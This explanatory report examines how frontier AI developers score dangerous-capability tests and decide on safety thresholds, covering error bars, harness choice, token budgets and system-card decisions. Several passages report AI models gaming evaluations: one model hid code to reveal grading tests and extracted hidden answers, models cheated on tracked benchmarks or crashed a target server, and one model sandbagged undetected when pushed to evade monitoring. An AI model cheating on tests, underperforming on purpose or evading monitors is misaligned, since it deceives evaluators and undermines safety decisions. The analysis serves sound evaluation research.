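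| Rule for solving a task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Succeed in all 5 attempts | 0.03% |
| Succeed in most of 5 attempts | 6% |
| Succeed in a single attempt (pass@1) | 20% |
| Succeed at least once in 3 | 49% |
| Succeed at least once in 4 | 59% |
| Succeed at least once in 5 (pass@5) | 67% |
| Succeed at least once in 10 (pass@10) | 89% |

This model scores below a 50 percent threshold with three attempts and above it with four. A percentage threshold is therefore incomplete unless the framework also specifies the number of attempts.

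Pass@10 can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. If a model always solves 10 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 is also 20 percent, and its pass@10 is no higher. Most models fall between these extremes, and only the results for individual tasks show where.

The right number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can usually see that an attack failed and easily try again, so a high k is realistic. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to discover a mistake, so pass@1 is more realistic.

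Some tests also tell the model whether an answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, with or without a verdict after each one on whether it was correct. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark they examined. The verdicts helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A programmer can often get such a verdict by running the code, but someone asking an expert question usually can't, so a score obtained with verdicts may overstate how well a model does in ordinary use.

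### How uncertain is a score from fifty tasks?

Even when everyone agrees on the rules, 50 tasks are a small sample of what a hacker might want to do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that researchers rarely treated evaluations as experiments with a margin of error, and showed how to apply standard statistics to them. If a model solves a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

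SE = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For 23 successes in 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 32 to 60 percent. If the developer drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Because this interval includes 50 percent, a score of 46 percent is weak evidence that the model is below a 50 percent threshold. The developer would need about 600 independent tasks for the interval around a score of 46 percent to exclude 50 percent.

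Related tasks make the uncertainty larger. Suppose the 50 hacking tasks use ten simulated computers, with five tasks on each. A model that can't get into one of the computers fails all five of its tasks, so the fifth failure adds little information. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of tasks in the same group:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in one group, s̄ is the average score over all tasks, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Each product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within groups tend to be similar, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in a group, the standard error rises from 7 to 12 points and the interval runs from 22 to 70 percent. With perfect correlation,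 the test in effect has only ten tasks, and the interval runs from 15 to 77 percent.

The correction can be just as large on real benchmarks. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It nearly doubled the standard error on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test.

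The simple formula also works poorly for scores near 0 or 100 percent, where many safety results lie. If a model solves none of the 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For zero successes in 50 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7 percent. For 23 successes, it runs from 33 to 60 percent, almost the same as the simple interval. In their simulations with 100 tasks, 95 percent intervals from the simple formula contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. They also found that Miller's correction for groups gives unreliable intervals on small tests.

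More runs of the same 50 tasks reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance, which cuts the standard error by about 42 percent. The remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on exactly the tasks tested, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all tasks of that kind. Enough runs can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but the interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider. A framework that specifies a percentage on a named test seems to refer to benchmark accuracy, although the danger it's meant to catch depends on generalized accuracy.

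Some evaluators now allow for both sources of error. AISI calculates the uncertainty of its results on hacking tasks by randomly resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times. For two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper limits were still very uncertain because the models solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR usually reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden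 there to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

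The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates diverge partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If those results change from failure to success, the model's estimated success rate may still be above half on the suite's longest tasks, in which case the time horizon is an extrapolation beyond them. Leaving out the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

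All three rules can skew the result. METR's standard rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Cheating is harder to distinguish from success in a test of hacking ability, since breaking into the grading system takes some of the skill being tested. It would be better to close the loophole and repeat the task.

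METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Cheating had much less effect on earlier tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's logs and found that models had succeeded by cheating in 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. The share was 4.8 percent on an internal benchmark, where some models crashed a server they were supposed to break into. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases.

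The scoring rule also affects some models far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent on another tracker, from the security company Gray Swan. Both are designed to detect cheating, so the rates in an ordinary test may be lower. But if two models have the same recorded score, counting cheating as failure could lower one model's score by a few points and the other's by half.

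### The same model with better notes

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the test software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

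The organisation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when a game gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
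| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by 3 in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness, so the higher score did not come from a larger budget.

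OpenAI had already argued in July that its own settings match the way people actually use its models. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

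ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the support its maker designed. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but safety thresholds concern what a model can do with such support, since anyone misusing a model would use the best software available. A developer that tested dangerous abilities only in generic software could miss a difference of this size.

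### Why safety tests tend to score too low

Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance, biases safety test scores downwards. Most shortcuts lower the score, including allowing only one attempt, setting a small budget, using generic software and counting refusals as failures. Leaked answers and undetected cheating can raise it, but a tester who is short of time or money will usually get a score that is too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

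AISI's *More compute, more capability* varies the number of tokens a model may process while working on a hacking task and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, the same change increased it from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Around 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

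Longer tasks take more tokens. According to AISI, a model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the attempt is scored as a failure even if the model was making progress. The error also grows as models improve, because newer ones make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

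Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million also improved results on two programming benchmarks by about 25 percent. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and the same software for every model, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve. A tester who adapted the software to each model would probably get higher scores.

More tokens don't always help, however. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model seemed to use up its tokens without getting closer to a solution. It also reports that most successes on the tasks that models could solve came within 2.5 million tokens, and that extra tokens below that limit barely improved results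 on Cybench. These findings don't rule out gains from the much larger budgets AISI used. AISI sensibly recommends raising the budget until the score stops rising and reporting the whole curve.

Elicitation can also push a score too high. If a tester tries twenty prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports the best result, some of the improvement is luck. The International Network suggests adjusting prompts and settings on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and using the rest only for the final score, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. For a test with 50 tasks, that leaves 10 to 15 for the final score. At a score of 46 percent, the standard error would be 13 to 16 points, so the split keeps lucky prompt choices from inflating the score but makes it much less precise. A developer with only 50 tasks would do better to write more tasks.

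A model may also score low because it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. No reporting convention can correct this, because the problem is in the model's behaviour.

### Low scores for safety, high scores for sales

A developer advertising a new model has reason to choose the best software, the largest budget and the most favourable benchmarks. The start of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 percent and doesn't mention the 62.7 percent from the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent score is genuine, and OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the settings behind it, but it is the highest of the twelve results that ARC Prize lists.

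Readers compare headline scores with scores from other tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score look thirteen times as high as Sol's, but under equal conditions it was about eight times as high.

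A developer can report scores selectively even when it uses the same software for every run. Suppose a test has 50 tasks whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, so that a model solves half of them on average. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the developer runs the test five times, the highest score will average 57 percent and the lowest 43 percent. The developer could put the highest score in an advertisement and the lowest in a safety report, and both would be real results from identical settings.

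Developers seldom publish all their runs, so how often they do this is unknown. General reporting habits are better documented. In 2024, Miller described a "highest number is best" attitude, in which companies print the leading score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. He also noted that results on ordinary question-and-answer tests mostly lacked margins of error. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a related problem in academic papers, a "publication elicitation gap", in which published claims about what models can do reflect limited testing. It argues that a claim about a model's ability means little unless the researchers describe how they elicited that ability.

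As with compute estimates, developers may look harder for errors in results that disappoint them. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 software because Sol's low score puzzled its staff, and they found what the company considers a real flaw. A surprisingly low score on a test of dangerous abilities deserves the same investigation, but the developer has no commercial reason to start one. None of these cases shows a developer deliberately weakening a safety test. Still, a company that advertises scores obtained with its own software, a large budget and several attempts knows how to get a high score. If its safety report uses generic software and a single attempt, the model could fall below a threshold in that report but above it under the advertised conditions.

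## How do developers decide when a result falls close to a safety threshold?

When the margin of error around a test score includes the threshold, the developer still has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards. Developers usually explain such decisions in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. These cards show that the decision can depend as much on what evidence the developer requires as on the score.

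### Two rules for one score

Under a rule-in approach, a developer treats a threshold as crossed only if the evidence shows that the model has crossed it, while under a rule-out approach, the developer treats it as crossed unless the evidence shows that the model has not. The choice between them, like the choice of guard band in engineering, determines whether an uncertain result counts for or against the developer. The table applies both rules to a test of 50 independent tasks with a threshold of 50 percent. It treats the evidence as showing that the model has or has not crossed the threshold only if the whole 95 percent interval supports that conclusion.

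| Score | 95% interval | Rule in | Rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 23 to 49% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 46% | 32 to 60% | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| 54% | 40 to 68% | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| 64% | 51 to 77% | Crossed | Crossed |

The rules give different results for every score from 38 to 62 percent. With 200 tasks, that range shrinks to about 43 to 57 percent. As with guard bands, developers benefit from precise testing only under the rule that counts uncertainty against them.

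Anthropic's policy uses the rule-out approach. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows more discretion. Each of its automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for more research. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists as an open question how to determine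 that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Warnings and margins

Some developers set a warning level below the threshold to give themselves time to prepare. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Anthropic used a similar checkpoint for AI research, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the security standard for the next level.

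The right distance between the warning and the threshold depends on how fast models improve, how long safeguards take to build, and how accurate the scores are. If test scores rise by 4 points a month and safeguards take three months to build, the warning for a 50 percent threshold should come at 38 percent, assuming the scores are exact. If scores can be up to 14 points too low, the warning should come at 24 percent.

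Reaching a safety margin triggers the safeguards themselves, not just preparation for them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to build a safety margin into their criteria for acceptable risk. It doesn't specify the margin's size, so two signatories could choose very different ones. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also call for margins that allow for uncertainty in both the risk estimate and the safeguards. They favor setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and erring on the side of safety where data are scarce.

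### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ranks its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, ASL-3 safeguards were intended for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

To test how much Claude models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write such a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had put the acceptable limit at a ratio of 2.8 and the start of "significant additional risk" at 5.

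Opus 4 was therefore within the limit, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them.

The trial's small size supports that caution. Anthropic reports plus or minus 13 points on both averages. If these are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, with the other group still at 63 percent, the ratio would have been 2.9, above 2.8.

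No result in this trial could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the control group averaged 25 percent and a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative criterion. If that means the difference between the two averages, a perfect score would give only 0.75. On this reading, no result could have confirmed the danger, although the trial could still help to rule it out.

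The trial measured the quality of written plans. Anthropic then had to judge how well such plans predict real danger and how close to 2.8 was too close. It was unsure, and the wording of its policy determined what it decided. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic also cited the model's clear improvement over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent would rule the danger out, a score above 80 would rule it in, and anything in between would require further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5, so neither result ruled the danger out. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" and decided that it didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, whereas for Opus 4 the company stressed that it could not rule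 the danger out. Other evidence also supported the Sonnet 4 decision, including a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial and reassuring reports from Deloitte's experts.

The decision on Opus 4 confused some readers. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but a precautionary status is easier to reverse. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

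In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial with human participants for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it examined. Developers without such a trial have to infer from question-and-answer tests or simulated tasks how much a model would help a person. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether such tests capture a model's potential to help an amateur develop a biological weapon.

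### A precautionary "High"

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports each result twice, the second time counting refusals as correct.

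| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, which counts them as correct answers, Astra would have exceeded only two. The adjustment is reasonable for a rule-out decision because it gives the highest score the model could have reached. It raised the score on the 60-question tacit knowledge test from 63 to 90 percent, which corresponds to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. The adjustment mattered less than this increase suggests, because leaving the refusals out gives 38 of 44, or 86 percent,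 which is still above the threshold.

OpenAI's framework has no formula for converting three results out of four into a High rating. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had matched or beaten people on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills. Anthropic's rule required all four, so the model had not reached the threshold. On the same virology questions, Anthropic sets its threshold at the average expert score, 22.1 percent, while OpenAI sets its threshold at 31 percent, near the 80th percentile of experts. A model that scored 25 percent would reach only Anthropic's threshold.

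Astra's biology scores gave OpenAI a reason for concern, and under its precautionary approach that was enough for a High rating. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people could still change this conclusion. It also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to show differences between models. If so, models will keep exceeding those thresholds, and OpenAI will need other evidence to withdraw a High rating.

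### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no set score. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's wording became firmer in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met it.

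The designation rested mainly on experiments supervised by OpenAI's own experts, who could not give Astra ideas or direct its research. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

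OpenAI relied less on benchmark scores. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited these results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI gave more weight to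 its own experiments and chose the stricter label.

The difference between "cannot rule out" and "meets" also affected what OpenAI had to do. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. On 7 August, the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it also announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, so by its own account it never had a model that was both officially Critical and inadequately protected. A strict rule-out approach would have required a halt from 7 August unless OpenAI had already specified those safeguards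 and standards.

### Thresholds without a number

Thresholds described in words rather than numbers are also common for AI research, where developers worry that models could speed up their own improvement. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if its effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level includes a numerical test, which is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But somebody has to decide what counts as a generation. The speed-up must also last several months, so developers using this measure can confirm the danger only after it has begun.

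Astra found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, still below the indicative threshold for High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes any low score weaker evidence of low capability, though it doesn't show that Astra held back in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked it to.

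Anthropic surveyed its own researchers to help decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Those surveyed reported some gains in productivity, and all agreed that the model did not meet the threshold. In automated tests, Opus 4 exceeded the threshold on one task, training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and did worse than its predecessor on a newer set of research tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model lacked the capability, based on the survey and on results well below the thresholds in "most" tests. If a single result above a test threshold had been enough to prevent that conclusion, the robot task would have changed the decision.

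Staff know things about the work that no benchmark measures, but they also have a stake in the company's plans, and their answers depend on which question they are asked. A model could double everyone's output and still be unable to replace a junior colleague, so a unanimous "no" on replacement is little evidence about productivity. Surveys can also help set thresholds, as when OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts for its Critical biology tests. The result is less likely to influence opinions about where a threshold belongs if the developer collects those opinions before it sees the score.

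Some results also depend on another AI system's judgement. In SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in software, OpenAI decided that the public grading program couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had an AI agent review each attempt instead. This may well be more accurate, but if the grader and the tested model are closely related, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that the result is correct.

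Anthropic's recent decisions often rest on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not capabilities at the next level, CB-2, which concern novel ones. On AI research, it finds that the model is "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers and has not caused a dramatic acceleration. That finding depends heavily on how "close" and "dramatic" are interpreted, though Anthropic supports it with the comparison to Mythos 5.

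Comparing each new model with the previous one saves effort but can hide slow change. On a set of creative biology questions with no clear threshold, Opus 4 scored 45 percent and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41, each with an error of 8 to 10 points. Anthropic took the similar scores as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more dangerous. Ten four-point increases would take the score from 41 to 81 percent without any model standing out from the one before. Anthropic itself warned of this "frog-boiling effect" and declined to treat the test as strong evidence. A fixed reference point prevents this drift, which is a good reason for OpenAI to compare its models with the tools of 2021 and for Anthropic to use those of 2023.

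It is also hard to tell from a system card alone whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a February 2026 Anthropic risk report. Anthropic supplied an unpublished document for the review, with results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3, but he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and didn't expect it to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. An unreliable process can still produce a correct decision, especially when models are clearly below the threshold and almost any method would reach the same answer.

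### When the test or the threshold changes

Developers sometimes retire a test just after a model exceeds its threshold. For its early-warning checkpoint on software tasks, Anthropic used a METR exercise in removing near-duplicates from a file. If more than 20 percent of attempts succeeded, the company could not rule out the ability it was testing for. Opus 4 succeeded in 33 percent of attempts (15 of 46) and Sonnet 4 in 28 percent (8 of 29). Anthropic then declared the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". It made a similar statement about the virology questions, because even the older Sonnet 3.7 exceeded the expert average.

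A test that every recent model passes can't show that a new one is safe. But if a developer drops each test once a model passes it, only tests the model fails will remain, and the results will look reassuring whatever the model can do. Under a policy that requires developers to rule out dangerous capabilities, a test result that can't rule one out should count as a reason for safeguards until a harder test replaces that test.

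OpenAI's replacement of its Critical biology tests is easier to defend. In the Astra card, it retired two of its three tests and added three new ones. In one retired test, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Some versions of the model worked out from a setting's name in the test software that only one answer was correct. The other test compared a model's DNA designs with the predictions of existing software, so a model could score well by copying the software's errors. OpenAI had begun work on replacements before it tested Astra, and it published results on the retired tests one last time. Astra scored 0 percent against a threshold of 30 on the first and 11 percent against 90 on the second. It also stayed below every threshold on the new tests, so the retired tests would have led to the same conclusion. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and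 expects to change them, so when a model comes closer to them, it will be worth checking again whether a change in the tests alters the conclusion.

Changes to the list of dangers can matter more than changes to a test, because once a developer removes a category, no score in it can trigger the framework's safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category for further research. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed responses from society as a whole. It also said that materials for nuclear weapons are difficult to obtain and that studying the risk requires classified information. Two months earlier, Raman and colleagues had included persuasion and manipulation in their list of potentially intolerable risks. They argued that frameworks focused on catastrophic misuse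 neglect slower harm to society, an argument that also applies to OpenAI's later change.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating from earlier promises. Anthropic described its definition of the next level, ASL-4, as preliminary and open to revision. That is fair, because nobody can write a precise threshold for a danger nobody has studied yet. The critics' concern is also fair, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

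OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower the level of protection it requires if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Stating these conditions in advance is better than inventing them under pressure, but OpenAI again decides for itself whether the change meaningfully increases risk.

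### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake is worse. Let F be the cost of applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and M the cost of failing to apply them to one that does. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

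p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 1 percent. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the cutoff is about 9 percent. A rule-in approach that waits for 95 percent certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so even a small reduction in the chance of such harm can justify considerable expense.

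Safeguards triggered by a false alarm still burden users as well as the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions about science. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, which kept them from many attackers but also from many defenders who could have used them to find and repair flaws.

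A developer bears the delay and lost customers when it acts on a result, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm if it missed a real danger. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore demand more evidence before acting than the public would want. This incentive is stronger at higher risk levels. A false alarm at ASL-3 meant some blocked questions, but a mistaken Critical rating could halt development of a company's best model. The tests for those higher levels are also the newest and least settled.

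## Is there evidence that recorded values gather on the favourable side?

A single recorded value just under a threshold doesn't show how it got there, but many values together can help show whether people are responding to the threshold. If nobody is, the number of values just below it should match what the rest of the distribution predicts. Economists call an excess of values just on the favourable side bunching, and have found it in pollution readings, fuel economy ratings and published statistics. No published study appears to have tested for bunching in AI compute figures, and developers publish too few figures for such a test to work yet.

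### Measuring the excess

The usual method starts with a histogram, which sorts the recorded values into narrow bins and counts the values in each. The analyst sets aside the bins near the threshold, fits a smooth curve through the others, and uses the curve to predict what the missing bins would hold if the threshold had no effect. The excess mass is the difference between the actual and predicted counts, added up over the bins just on the favourable side:

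B = Σ (nⱼ − n̂ⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of values in bin j and n̂ⱼ is the predicted number. Dividing B by the sum of the predictions gives the excess as a percentage.

In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) applied this approach to the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which buyers pay on cars with high fuel consumption. The tax drops by a step at every rating ending in .5 miles per gallon. Between 1991 and 2009, 99 taxed models had ratings ending in .4, and 150 had ratings ending in .5. A curve fitted to the other ratings predicted that 124.8 of these 249 models would be on the favourable side, so the actual number was about 25 models, or 20 percent, more than predicted. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 times in 10,000.

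A second method, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, checks for a sudden jump at the threshold. It estimates how densely the values lie just above the threshold (f⁺) and just below it (f⁻), using separate fits for the two sides, and compares them:

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

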